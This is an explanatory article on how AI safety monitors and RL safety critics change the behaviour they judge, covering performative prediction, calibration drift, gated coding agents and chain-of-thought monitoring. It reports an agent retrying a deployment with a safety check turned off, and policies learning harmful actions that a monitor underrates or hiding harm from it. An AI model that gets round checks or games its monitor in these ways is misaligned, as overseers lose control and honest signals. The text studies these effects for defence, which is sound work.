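# When safety monitors reshape the behaviour they are trained to judge

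## What safety monitors do, and why using them changes their data

A safety monitor is a learned model that scores how likely another AI system's behaviour is to be harmful or dishonest. Developers use the scores to alert people, block actions, and train the system to avoid behaviour that scores badly. Blocking actions and training on the scores both change the behaviour the monitor judges. As a result, its accuracy before deployment may no longer hold, and the next version of the monitor is trained on data that the current version helped to produce. Machine-learning researchers study this kind of feedback as performative prediction, a framework they developed with lending, traffic and recommendation systems in mind rather than AI agents.

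### A coding agent behind a gate

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, is a language model that edits files and runs commands for a programmer. In its "auto mode", a classifier checks the riskier commands before they run. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed command, but not the agent's explanations, which might sway the verdict. If the classifier judges a command dangerous, it blocks the command, and the agent receives the refusal as input, along with the reason and an instruction to find a safer path. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in one session, a person decides instead.

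On 10,000 real commands from Anthropic's employees, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. On 52 dangerous commands that the agent had attempted in real sessions, it missed 17%. The second set is small because it grows only when the agent attempts something dangerous and somebody catches and labels it. The classifier still did much better than human approval in a trial described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Each of 1,053 paid testers met one planted dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

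Anthropic then improved the classifier with help from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of the ones the classifier missed. Most of the improvement came from giving the classifier more context, such as whether a repository is public. Its miss rate on the attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

A developer might also retrain such a classifier on the logs collected while it is running. Those logs contain commands that ran, with their consequences; blocked commands, whose consequences were never observed; and commands that the agent proposed only because the classifier had refused an earlier one. If the developer also trains the agent on these sessions, the next agent will propose a different mix of commands from the start. The new classifier will not necessarily be worse, but it will no longer be learning about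 the agent that the first one monitored.

### Policies, monitors and shifting data

The agent in this loop is a *policy*, written π, which chooses actions or writes outputs. The classifier is a monitor that judges the policy's behaviour, and θ stands for the monitor's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from rewards, the corresponding monitor is a *safety critic*, which estimates the probability of a future failure after a given action in a given state.

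A monitor has good *calibration* if, for each risk score r, a fraction r of the behaviours given that score turn out to be harmful. Of a hundred commands with a score of 0.3, for example, about thirty should do damage. Calibration depends on the data as well as the monitor, so a monitor that is well calibrated on last month's commands can be poorly calibrated on this month's.

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) separates shifts with outside causes, such as an ageing population in a hospital's catchment area, from shifts caused by deploying the model. It also distinguishes a covariate shift, in which the mix of cases changes but each kind of case turns out as before, from a concept shift, in which the same kind of case starts to turn out differently. A monitor can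 face a covariate shift when an agent stops proposing mass deletions, and a concept shift when a deletion command that used to destroy files does nothing because a gate now intercepts it.

### Alarm, gate and training penalty

How much a monitor disturbs its own data depends on where its scores go.

A monitor used as a passive alarm only informs people. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes the standard arrangement at AI companies, in which separate models review transcripts of agents' actions, flag suspicious activity, and leave human reviewers to decide how to respond. The system in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) has several such layers, from probes on a model's internal activations to an investigating agent and human responders. The monitored model never receives the score, so the score alone does not change the model's behaviour.

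People install monitors so that they can act on the alarms. According to the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), monitoring is valuable because it can trigger automated safeguards or human review. Less obviously, alarms can affect later training when developers use them to decide what to train next. Some monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before answering. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that even if a developer used such a monitor only to find and close loopholes in training environments, this could put a kind of evolutionary pressure on the reasoning text over many training runs.

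A *gate* blocks any action with a score at or above a threshold τ. It immediately changes which actions are carried out, without changing the policy's parameters. It also changes what the policy does next, because the refusal is new input. For example, the Claude Code agent proposes a different command after a block.

A *training penalty* works on the policy itself. During reinforcement learning the developer subtracts a multiple of the monitor's score from the reward:

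total reward = task reward − λ × risk score

Here λ sets how heavily the score counts. Training makes high-reward outputs more common, so outputs with high risk scores become rarer. This can happen because the policy does less harm, or because it does as much harm as before in forms that the monitor scores low. The reward is the same either way. OpenAI has reported accidentally grading some of its models' chains of thought during reinforcement learning. It found no clear reduction in how well the reasoning could be monitored, though it could not rule out subtler effects. It still tries to avoid grading chains of thought because it expects that enough of this pressure would make them harder to monitor.

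A gate can act as a training penalty even if the developer didn't write one. If the gate runs while the policy trains, a blocked command contributes nothing to finishing the task, so training will favour commands that pass.

### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) provides the general theory. It opens with a bank that predicts which borrowers will default. The bank charges the risky ones higher interest, which makes them more likely to default, so the prediction becomes one of the causes of the outcome.

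The worry is much older than machine learning. *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), traces it to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. In the 1950s, Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon answered that a published forecast can still come true if the outcome responds to it without sudden jumps.

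Perdomo and colleagues bring the problem into machine learning by defining a *distribution map*, D(θ), which takes a model's parameters θ and returns the distribution of cases and outcomes that results from deploying that model. For a monitor, D(θ) is the distribution of behaviour and harm that one would see with that monitor in place. Ordinary machine learning assumes that D(θ) is the same for every θ.

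Let z be a case together with its outcome, and let ℓ(z; θ) be the loss, a number that grows with the model's error on z. The *performative risk* of a model is its average loss on the data that it induces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], where z comes from D(θ)

The parameters θ appear in both the predictions and the data, so changing θ to fit the data better also changes the data. This makes the quantity hard to minimise.

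The common practical response is *repeated retraining*, which the theory calls repeated risk minimisation. The developer deploys a model, collects the resulting data, fits the best model to them, and deploys that one:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], where z comes from D(θₜ)

Each model is the best answer to the world its predecessor made. Whether the sequence ever settles depends on how sharply the data react to the model. If it does settle, it settles on a *performatively stable* model, one that is already the best fit to the data from its own deployment:

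θₛ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], where z comes from D(θₛ)

A monitor is at a stable point if retraining it on the data collected while it is in use produces the same monitor. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the developer finds no reason in the data to change the monitor, even if a better one exists.

A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest loss of all when each candidate faces the data that it would itself induce:

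θₒ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], where z comes from D(θ)

The two definitions differ by a single symbol, but stability is much easier to check than optimality. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that a developer can check stability with data from one deployment, by refitting the model and seeing whether it changes. To check optimality, the developer would have to know how well every other possible model would have performed on the data its own deployment would have produced, and most of those models are never deployed.

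### The biased coin

A coin-flipping example from Perdomo and colleagues shows how far apart these solutions can lie. It is easy to read as a story about a monitor. Let X be +1 for commands that look suspicious and −1 for commands that look routine, and let Y be 1 if a command does harm. The monitor predicts a probability of harm of ½ + θX, so a larger θ means a sharper separation between the two kinds. The true probability is

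½ + μX + εθX

The term μX is the same whichever monitor is in use, and εθX is the effect of the prediction itself. In this example, μ and ε are both 0.2 and the loss is squared error.

With no monitor in place, suspicious commands do harm 70% of the time and routine ones 30%. Ordinary supervised learning fits these data exactly, with θ = μ = 0.2. Once the monitor is in use, the harm rate for suspicious commands rises to 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 74%, so the monitor's prediction of 70% is too low. Repeated retraining gives θ = 0.24, then 0.248, then 0.2496, approaching the stable solution μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. At that value, the monitor correctly predicts a 75% harm rate for suspicious commands.

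The optimal solution is μ/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.333.

| Solution | θ | Predicted harm, suspicious commands | Actual harm once deployed | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.2 | 70% | 74% | 0.1940 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

The model with the lowest loss overstates the risk of suspicious commands by almost seven percentage points, whereas the stable model predicts it exactly. The overstating model has a lower loss because outcomes are easier to predict when their probability is further from 50%. Even a forecaster who knows that a coin lands heads with probability p has an average squared error of p(1 − p), which is 0.1875 at 75% and about 0.179 at 76.7%. By exaggerating the risk, the optimal model pushes outcomes closer to certainty, which reduces this unavoidable error by more than the model's miscalibration adds.

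Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these two routes to a low loss *learning*, which is fitting the present data better, and *steering*, which is changing the data so that it is easier to predict. In the coin example, switching from the stable model to the optimal one raises the loss on the present data by about 0.007, but the data then shifts in response, which lowers the loss by about 0.011.

The monitor's loss does not measure how much harm occurs. Going down the table, the loss improves while suspicious commands become more harmful. "Optimal" here means that the monitor predicts as well as possible, so a developer who wants a safe system has to specify safety as a separate objective.

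### Warnings that should not come true

With a positive ε the coin is a *self-fulfilling* prediction, because forecasting harm makes harm more likely. A *self-negating* prediction makes the outcome it forecasts less likely. Fybish and Susnjak give a hospital example of each. A model that forecasts death may lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies. A model that forecasts readmission may prompt a follow-up that keeps the patient at home. Kim and Perdomo (2022), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, study the broader situation in which decision-makers act on predictions to get better outcomes. In one of their cases, which Kehrenberg and colleagues retell, a school district predicts which pupils will fail to graduate so that it can help them, and it wants those predictions to be wrong by the end of the year.

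Safety monitors are usually like the school district. They flag a command that would delete a production database in order to prevent the deletion. Let the *feedback coefficient* b be the change in observed harm per unit of predicted risk. This coefficient takes the place of ε in the coin example, and it is negative when a monitor's warnings reduce harm.

Suppose b = −0.2 and μ is still 0.2. The ordinary solution, θ = 0.2, predicts that 70% of suspicious commands will do harm, and the actual rate drops to 66%. The stable solution is 0.2/1.2, or about 0.167, with predicted and actual harm both at 66.7%. The optimal solution is 0.2/1.4, or about 0.143. It predicts 64.3%, and the actual rate is 67.1%. So the most accurate monitor of the three understates the danger and prevents the least harm among the commands it warns about. This should concern anyone who tunes a monitor for accuracy, although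 the differences here are small because the feedback is weak. Harm among routine-looking commands moves the opposite way because the coin is symmetric, but this need not be true of a real monitor.

The intention to prevent harm does not guarantee a negative b either, because the effect of a warning depends on what happens after it. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent's deployment command failed a preliminary check, and the agent then retried with the check turned off.

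Medicine has the clearest worked example of this going wrong. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives palliative radiotherapy to all its end-stage cancer patients and wants to cut back. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth, then treats only the patients with better forecasts, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who lose the treatment are the ones it was helping, and they die sooner. The model still distinguishes long survivors from short ones as well as before, or better, so a hospital that checked only this would conclude that the deployment had gone well.

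Their paper also shows that if a model is well calibrated both before and after deployment, then acting on it changed nothing. Suppose the model correctly gave a group a 30% risk before deployment. If it still gives 30% and is still right once people act on it, their actions made no difference to that group. The proofs cover a simple setting, with two groups of patients and an earlier policy that treated everyone or no one. The case closest to a safety gate is the one where nobody was treated before and the new policy treats those at high risk. In that case, the model gets better at ranking patients by risk when its deployment does harm, and worse when its deployment does good.

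## How a safety critic filters a policy and learns from what remains

In reinforcement learning, a safety critic can change thousands of times in one training run, and the policy it filters changes with it. Two designs from 2020 involved most of the choices that designers of later systems have to make.

### One turn of the loop

Suppose a four-legged robot is learning to run. Its policy picks motor commands, and the only safety information is a signal I(s), which is 1 if the robot has fallen in state s and 0 otherwise. A fall ends the episode. The robot first collects trajectories, which record the state, action, next state, reward and failure signal at each step. It stores them in a *replay buffer*, from which training draws its samples.

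The next step is to fit the critic. The mistake that causes a fall often comes several steps before it, so the critic has to learn which earlier actions lead to falls. It does this with a *Bellman backup*, which defines the risk at one step in terms of the risk at the next:

Q(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) × γ × E[Q(s′, a′)]

Here Q(s, a) is the critic's score for action a in state s, s′ is the state that follows, and a′ is the action that some policy takes there. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant failures count for less. The score is 1 if the robot has already fallen, and otherwise it is the discounted average risk one step later. Training adjusts the critic's parameters to reduce the squared difference between the two sides of the equation, averaged over samples from the buffer.

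The critic then serves as a gate with threshold τ. An engineer can implement the gate by *masking*, which sets the probability of every rejected action to zero and scales up the rest, or by *resampling*, which draws new actions from the policy until one passes. Either way, the robot ends up following a filtered policy, π̄:

π̄(a | s) ∝ π(a | s) if Q(s, a) < τ, and 0 otherwise

The next step updates the policy to earn as much reward as it can while keeping its average risk score under a limit. The usual method subtracts λ × (Q − limit) from the reward, raising λ while the policy is over the limit and lowering it otherwise. This subtraction is a training penalty, so the same critic both blocks actions and shapes the policy that proposes them.

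The new policy then acts through the gate, and its trajectories refill the buffer. Because the buffer has no outcomes for rejected actions, the critic can score them only by generalising from similar actions or from older data. The backup also does not specify which policy picks a′. The contents of the buffer and the choice of a′ together determine which policy's behaviour the critic's scores reflect.

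### SQRL: a critic for the policy it filters

*Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method called SQRL. A robot first practises an easy task where failures are tolerable, such as in a simulator, and then learns a harder task while the safety critic filters its actions.

SQRL uses a discount of γ = 0.7 and a threshold of τ = 0.1 by default. With so steep a discount, the score reflects how soon a failure would occur as well as how likely it is. An action that makes a fall certain in six steps scores 0.7⁶, or about 0.12, so the gate rejects it, but the gate would accept the action if the fall were seven steps away, because the score would be about 0.08.

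Srinivasan and colleagues had to decide which policy's risk the critic should estimate. Ordinary training data include experience from the clumsy policies at the start of the run. Suppose the robot takes a careful step and an early policy then topples it. The backup raises the estimated risk of the careful step, although a better policy would have stayed upright. A critic that learns from all of these data can therefore overestimate risk.

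Their answer was to define the critic's score under the filtered policy, as the discounted probability of failure when the gate also screens every later action. This definition is circular, because the scores set the gate and the gate changes the failure rates the scores have to match. A critic that satisfied it would be performatively stable, since its scores would be accurate for the behaviour its own gate lets through.

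The code, however, samples a′ from the unconstrained policy when it computes the backup. According to an appendix to the paper, the critic is too pessimistic early in training and scores most actions as likely failures, so a gate based on it would reject most of the safe actions that lead to higher reward.

Sampling from the unconstrained policy in the backup avoids relying on a bad early gate, but the score then also counts dangers that a good gate would remove. For example, after a careful step, the unconstrained policy might have a 30% chance of choosing a motion that makes the robot fall at once. With two discounts, the careful step scores 0.3 × 0.7², or about 0.15, and the gate rejects it. If the backup had used the filtered policy, and the gate reliably caught the bad motion, the careful step would have scored close to zero. The difference between the two scores shrinks if the policy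 learns to propose acceptable actions by itself, which SQRL encourages with a training penalty during the second phase.

SQRL also uses two buffers. The policy learns from a large store of past experience, while the critic learns from a small store of the filtered policy's recent trajectories. Srinivasan and colleagues report that the small buffer seemed to give better estimates of failure. They also trained a simulated four-legged robot, the Minitaur, with and without online updates to the critic. With the updates, the robot fell less often on average in the first phase and earned much more reward in the second, which they attribute to a less pessimistic critic.

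The gate also affects which examples the critic is trained on. In the first phase, SQRL favours actions that score just below τ, so the critic gets data near the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable risk. In the second phase, it samples several candidate actions, discards the risky ones and favours those with higher probability under the policy. If every candidate is too risky, the robot takes the least risky one. This usually steadies the robot but limits the reward it can collect for the rest of the episode.

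All the experiments ran in simulation. In the "drunk spider" task, an agent with noisy movements can reach its goal over a narrow bridge between two lava pits or by a longer path around them. With SQRL, the agent fell into the lava in 1% of episodes while learning. The Minitaur robot trained at 0.3 metres per second and then had to run at 0.4. It fell about 5% of the time with SQRL, and about three times as often with the same algorithm without a safety critic. In the hardest task, a five-fingered hand had to turn a cube, and it dropped the cube less with SQRL than with any other method. With the unconstrained algorithm, the hand dropped the cube more but performed the task better, so the critic was probably too cautious here.

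Srinivasan and colleagues also prove that every policy in the second phase stays below the risk threshold if four assumptions hold. The critic must be exactly right. Its earlier data must cover every state and action that comes up later. Every safe state must have at least one safe action. Any action that can lead directly to failure must do so with a probability above the threshold, which rules out small risks. They make these assumptions for the proof, not for the experiments. The coverage assumption is especially awkward here because a faster gait takes the robot to states it did not visit at the slower speed.

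### Conservative Safety Critics: exaggerating risk on purpose

In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) deliberately made the critic pessimistic, whereas SQRL tried to limit pessimism. A half-trained critic may give a dangerous action a low risk score because the robot has never tried anything like it, so they wanted the critic to err on the side of caution.

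Their method adapts conservative Q-learning, a technique for learning from a fixed dataset that deliberately underestimates the value of unfamiliar actions. They reversed the sign so that the critic overestimates risk. Training minimises

α × (E[Q(s, a_buffer)] − E[Q(s, a_π)]) + ½ × E[(Q(s, a_buffer) − backup)²]

where a_buffer is an action from the buffer and a_π is an action that the current policy would take in the same state. The last term is the ordinary Bellman error. The first part lowers the scores of recorded actions and raises the scores of actions that the current policy favours, with α setting the strength. If the current policy acts just like the policies that filled the buffer, the two averages cancel and there is no exaggeration. The further the policy moves from its recorded behaviour, the more the critic inflates its risk.

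The buffer accumulates experience from a series of filtered policies, but the backup uses the current policy without its filter. As in SQRL's code, the score is therefore calculated as if later actions will not be screened, and here it is also deliberately exaggerated.

The gate's algorithm draws an action from the policy, runs it if the critic's score is at most τ, and otherwise draws again. In practice, it draws 100 candidates and the robot takes the one with the lowest score, even if all of them are above τ. Choosing the lowest of many noisy scores tends to select actions whose risk the critic has underestimated, so some upward bias in the scores is useful.

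The threshold moves as well:

τ = (1 − γ) × (χ − F)

Here χ is the probability of failure per episode that the engineer will accept, and F is the average failure rate in the previous round of training. More failures in one round make the gate stricter in the next. If F rises above χ, the threshold is negative, so no ordinary risk score can pass and the robot chooses the least risky candidate.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues also limit how far the policy can move in one update. They measure the change by the *KL divergence*, which is zero for two identical probability distributions and grows as they separate, and they keep its average below δ. This gives a bound that holds with high probability after each update:

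failure probability ≤ χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) × γ × m/(1 − γ)²

ζ is the error from estimating F with a limited number of episodes. Δ is the average amount by which the critic overestimates the extra risk of the policy's actions, and m is the largest average extra risk, in absolute value, of the new policy's actions in any state. The bound loosens with larger updates and tightens when the critic overestimates more.

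To guarantee a failure probability below χ, the proof takes the worst case, m = 2, and requires Δ to exceed 2√(2δ)γ/(1 − γ) + (1 − γ)ζ. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, which are ordinary values in reinforcement learning, Δ would have to be at least 28, far more than is possible with risk scores between 0 and 1. The guarantee therefore requires much smaller updates or a shorter horizon. Smaller updates make successive policies more alike, so the exaggeration fades unless α grows. The proof also assumes that every executed action met the threshold, which the fallback rule does not ensure.

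The experimental results are better than this suggests. Bharadhwaj and colleagues simulated five tasks: a point-like agent and a car avoiding traps in a maze, a robot arm pushing a block without toppling it, the same arm keeping a block inside a boundary, and a four-legged Laikago robot walking without falling. They set χ to 0.03 and ran each method with four random seeds. Their method cut the rate of catastrophic failures by up to 50% compared with earlier safe-exploration methods, with similar or better task rewards. Some of the other methods also got close to zero failures eventually, but took longer.

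Even with χ = 0, quite a few failures occurred at first because the early critic was inaccurate. With only a binary failure signal, it had to be trained on some failures before it could predict any. Average failures fell below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes.

### Fresh data or stored data

*On-policy* learning uses only data from the current policy, while *off-policy* learning also reuses data from other policies. Fresh data show how the current policy behaves, but they are hard to collect and contain few failures once the policy is competent. Stored data are plentiful and varied, but they often come from policies that no longer exist.

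According to *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026), most safe reinforcement learning is on-policy, partly because off-policy critics tend to underestimate future cost. The policy update favours actions with low estimated cost, including those whose cost the critic has underestimated, and the backup then carries these underestimates to earlier steps.

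Li and colleagues correct for this with several critics that each predict a range of possible costs. They pool the predictions and discard the lowest. They still use the large buffer for learning, but check how much cost the robot is incurring with a small buffer of recent data. If that cost exceeds the limit, the robot explores less boldly. Like SQRL's small buffer, the recent data keep one part of the system close to current behaviour. The method still cannot control costs reliably early in training, when the critics have too little data.

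A critic can also learn about the wrong policy. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot-arm system in which one policy performs the task and a second, very cautious policy takes over when necessary. Earlier training methods filled the buffer with the cautious policy's actions, so the critic learned how safe it was to behave cautiously. But in use it had to judge the task policy, whose actions it had hardly any data on.

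Nakamura and colleagues fill half the buffer from each policy. In each backup, the next action a′ comes from the same policy as a, so the critic learns what follows from both kinds of behaviour. They tested this with a real robot arm lifting an open bag of sweets. Without the mixed buffer, the arm moved erratically and spilled sweets in 20% of trials. The complete method, which also trains the failure detector to give smoother scores, achieved safe, successful lifts 80% of the time, compared with 38% for a filter that simply switches between the policies. The 20% figure is better evidence for mixing, because both systems in the second comparison used the same critic. The task policy stayed fixed throughout. If it had been learning, its half of the buffer would have gone out of date.

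In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, by Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), the policy keeps changing. As it improves, failures become rare, and a critic trained on recent data can lose the ability to recognise them. Ju, Peters and Arenz therefore store safe and unsafe examples separately and train the critic on a fixed proportion of each. This mixture comes from no single policy and over-represents failures once the policy is good, so the critic's raw scores may not match the failure rate in use.

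Their critic learns from whether the robot failed within a set number of steps in each trajectory, without using a Bellman backup. Its labels therefore describe the filtered policy that was running when the robot collected the data. In simulations of a four-legged robot, looking 25 steps ahead, or half a second, worked best. At 50 steps, the critic was harder to train and often too cautious.

The filter used by Ju and colleagues adjusts risky actions slightly instead of rejecting them. This creates a mismatch in the policy update, because the policy proposed one action and the reward came from another. To address this, they penalise the policy for the distance between its usual action and the corrected one, so it learns to propose actions closer to those the filter would choose. The policy then needed fewer corrections, but it had also absorbed the critic's judgements, including any mistakes.

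### Training behind a filter that never changes

Filtering does not by itself make learning unstable. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a policy trained behind a perfect filter can still reach the best performance that any safe policy could achieve. A perfect filter changes an action only if that action would take the system out of the largest set of states from which it can avoid failure forever. The policy needs no information about the filter, as long as the same filter stays in place after training.

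The proof treats the filter as part of the environment, so choosing a forbidden action has the effect of the safe action that replaces it. As long as the filter stays the same, this is an ordinary learning problem with fixed rules, and the usual convergence results apply. In SQRL and Conservative Safety Critics, updating the critic changes those rules while the policy is still learning them. The theorem of Oh and colleagues therefore doesn't cover the loop, regardless of whether a learned critic could be perfect.

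### PACT and drift without a faulty critic

A policy can also drift when the safety signal is fixed and correct. *PACT* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained two-armed robots to avoid unsafe contact during tasks such as pouring water and stacking blocks. It started from diffusion policies, which produce an action by gradually removing noise from a random one. It calculated safety costs from the positions of objects using known formulas, not a learned critic, and PACT itself had no access to a task reward.

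The on-policy methods compared with PACT included advantage-weighted regression and rejection fine-tuning. In advantage-weighted regression, the policy imitates its own past actions and gives much more weight to those with lower safety costs. In rejection fine-tuning, it imitates only the episodes that were safe and successful. Both methods did moderately well at first and then collapsed, in some cases to almost no successful attempts.

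Wu and colleagues describe the collapse as consistent with self-reinforcing drift. The safety estimates for individual actions are noisy, so a handful of trajectories get most of the weight. The policy imitates them, its next trajectories are less varied, and the selection repeats. Eventually the robot stays in states that are safe but useless, and has no examples of useful behaviour to help it recover. Errors in a learned critic cannot explain the collapse, because the experiment used the true safety costs.

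The paper does not test each step of this explanation separately, but two of its results support it. A method in which a separate safe controller finished each attempt did not collapse, presumably because the controller kept supplying useful examples from outside the loop. PACT collapsed when it applied the full safety costs at once. Its normal version raises their weight in small steps, which limits the KL divergence between successive policies.

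With these smaller steps, PACT raised one standard diffusion policy's task success from 45% to 73%, averaged over seven simulated tasks, and its share of attempts without a safety violation from 41% to 65%. When Wu and colleagues trained the water-pouring policy only on stored attempts by the original policy, 28% of its attempts were safe, compared with 64% when it kept collecting new ones.

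## Why risk scores lose calibration once a policy is constrained by them

A risk score can fail at *ranking* or at *calibration*. Its ranking is good if harmful actions usually score higher than harmless ones, and its calibration is good if the scores match the actual harm rates. Researchers usually measure ranking with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful action scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Halving every score from a calibrated monitor would leave the AUROC unchanged, but the scores would then be half the actual harm rates.

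Calibration matters more for safety than for reward. According to *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning from stored data, a critic that estimates reward only has to rank actions correctly. But a policy's cost has to stay under a fixed limit, so a critic that underestimates cost can produce an unsafe policy.

A gate or training penalty can upset calibration by making harm rarer, by steering the policy towards actions whose risk the monitor underestimates, by hiding the outcomes of blocked actions, or by changing what the monitor's inputs mean. The fix depends on which of these has happened.

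### Harm becomes rarer

Suppose a monitor flags 90% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones, and a policy takes 10,000 actions. Training against the monitor then makes harmful actions less common.

| Harmful share of actions | Harmful actions flagged | Harmless actions flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 of 1,000 | 90 of 9,000 | 91% |
| 1% | 90 of 100 | 99 of 9,900 | 48% |
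| 0.1% | 9 of 10 | 100 of 9,990 | 8% |

The monitor still separates harmful from harmless actions as well as it did at the start, so its AUROC is the same. But if it gives every flagged action a risk of 91%, that figure is now eleven times too high. A team that tracked only the share of correct flags might conclude that the monitor had broken, even though the policy had become much safer.

Rescaling can repair this. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a flagged action is harmful are the overall odds of harm multiplied by a factor that depends on how well the monitor discriminates. Only the overall odds have changed, so

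new odds for a score = old odds for that score × (new overall odds ÷ old overall odds)

If the rate of harm falls from 10% to 0.1%, the odds of harm are divided by 111. A score of 91%, or odds of about ten to one, should then be corrected to about 8%. The correction keeps the scores in the same order, so the developer doesn't need to retrain the monitor or add new features.

The developer needs to know the new harm rate. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, mention two standard tools: a method by Saerens and colleagues for adjusting scores to a new base rate, and one by Lipton and colleagues for detecting and correcting the change with the classifier's own predictions. In the example, the monitor flags a fraction 0.9p + 0.01(1 − p) of all actions, where p is the harm rate, so one can solve for p without new labels. When harm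 is rare, this estimate is sensitive to small changes in the false-alarm rate. If that rate has risen from 1% to 1.1%, a true harm rate of 0.1% is estimated as 0.21%.

The correction also assumes that the remaining harmful actions resemble the old ones. A training penalty makes this unlikely because it most strongly discourages the actions with the highest scores. In the extreme case, training replaces all 900 flagged harmful actions with harmless ones and leaves the 100 that the monitor missed. This reduces the share of harmful actions from 10% to 1%, but the monitor, which used to detect 90% of them, now detects none, and rescaling its scores cannot restore detection.

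*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) measured calibration on a policy's own outputs during training. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained a small language model on mathematics problems. The reward for each answer was a larger judge model's estimate of the probability that the answer was correct. They had set the judge's scale beforehand on 1,024 answers from other models and kept it fixed.

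Over 25,600 answers, the judge's *expected calibration error*, the average gap between scores and actual frequencies after sorting the scores into bins, was 0.074. Its AUROC was 0.956. The judge's scores were slightly too pessimistic throughout the 100 training steps but did not get steadily worse.

A second run used only problems that the small model mostly failed. 17% of its answers were correct, but the judge's average estimate was 28%. Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute the gap to the scale, which they had fitted to answers of mixed difficulty, about 36% of them correct. The harder problems lowered the base rate without any feedback from the judge. The AUROC also fell, to 0.89, so correcting the base rate would probably not have fully restored the judge's performance.

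### The policy moves towards underrated actions

A risk score is an average over all the actions that receive it. Suppose a monitor gives every file deletion by a coding agent a score of 0.1. In 90% of deletions, the agent has checked that nobody needs the files, and these do harm 5% of the time. In the other 10% it hasn't checked, and these do harm 55% of the time. The monitor receives only the command, which looks the same either way. Its score is perfectly calibrated:

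0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 55% = 10%

Now a developer trains the agent with the score as a penalty. Both kinds of deletion incur the same penalty, but skipping the check saves time and so earns more reward. Unchecked deletions become more common. When they make up half of the total, the harm rate is

0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 55% = 30%

A score of 0.1 now means a 30% risk, although the monitor is the same and neither kind of deletion has become more dangerous. The agent can cause this shift without knowing that the monitor exists, by learning which actions earn more reward after the penalty.

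The monitor can also start to rank actions in the wrong order. Suppose downloads have a score of 0.2 and do harm 20% of the time. The average deletion used to be less risky than a download and is now riskier, but the monitor still ranks downloads as more dangerous.

Rescaling the score from 0.1 to 0.3 restores calibration only for the current mix of checked and unchecked deletions. The new score is six times too high for checked deletions and still far too low for unchecked ones. Retraining on recent commands would give the same 0.3, because nothing in the monitor's input distinguishes the two kinds. The monitor needs a new input feature, such as whether the agent looked at the files first. Retraining alone is enough only if the input already included that information and the old data had too few unchecked deletions for the monitor to learn from.

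In *Keep or Roll Back?*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) observed this kind of selection in simulated robots learning to put groceries in a basket. In each round, the robots attempted the task, a classifier picked out the apparent successes, and the robots trained on those. The classifier also trained on its own labels. The researchers compared these labels with the simulator's record of whether the object had reached the basket.

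In one round, the classifier accepted 65 of 196 failures. In two that were examined closely, the gripper was still holding a can at the edge of the basket when the attempt ended, and the final image differed from a success by only a few pixels. The classifier from before the first round gave these two failures scores of 0.96 and 0.95. So the classifier had this weakness from the start, which began to matter when the robot's behaviour changed.

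On average, the classifier accepted 5% of failures in the first round. The rate then went up and down, peaking at 32% in the sixth round. The robots' success rates still rose by about 21 percentage points by the end. A general-purpose vision-language model that had no part in the training was also inaccurate, accepting between 28% and 46% of failures on average, depending on the round.

In reinforcement learning, Bellman backups also spread a safety critic's underestimates to earlier actions. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) counters this with an upper confidence bound, which raises the estimated cost where the critic is uncertain. According to *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026), overestimates spread less because the policy avoids actions that look costly. But this avoidance also makes overestimates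 harder to correct than underestimates, because the policy may never retry those actions and see outcomes that could expose the mistake.

### Blocked actions leave no outcomes

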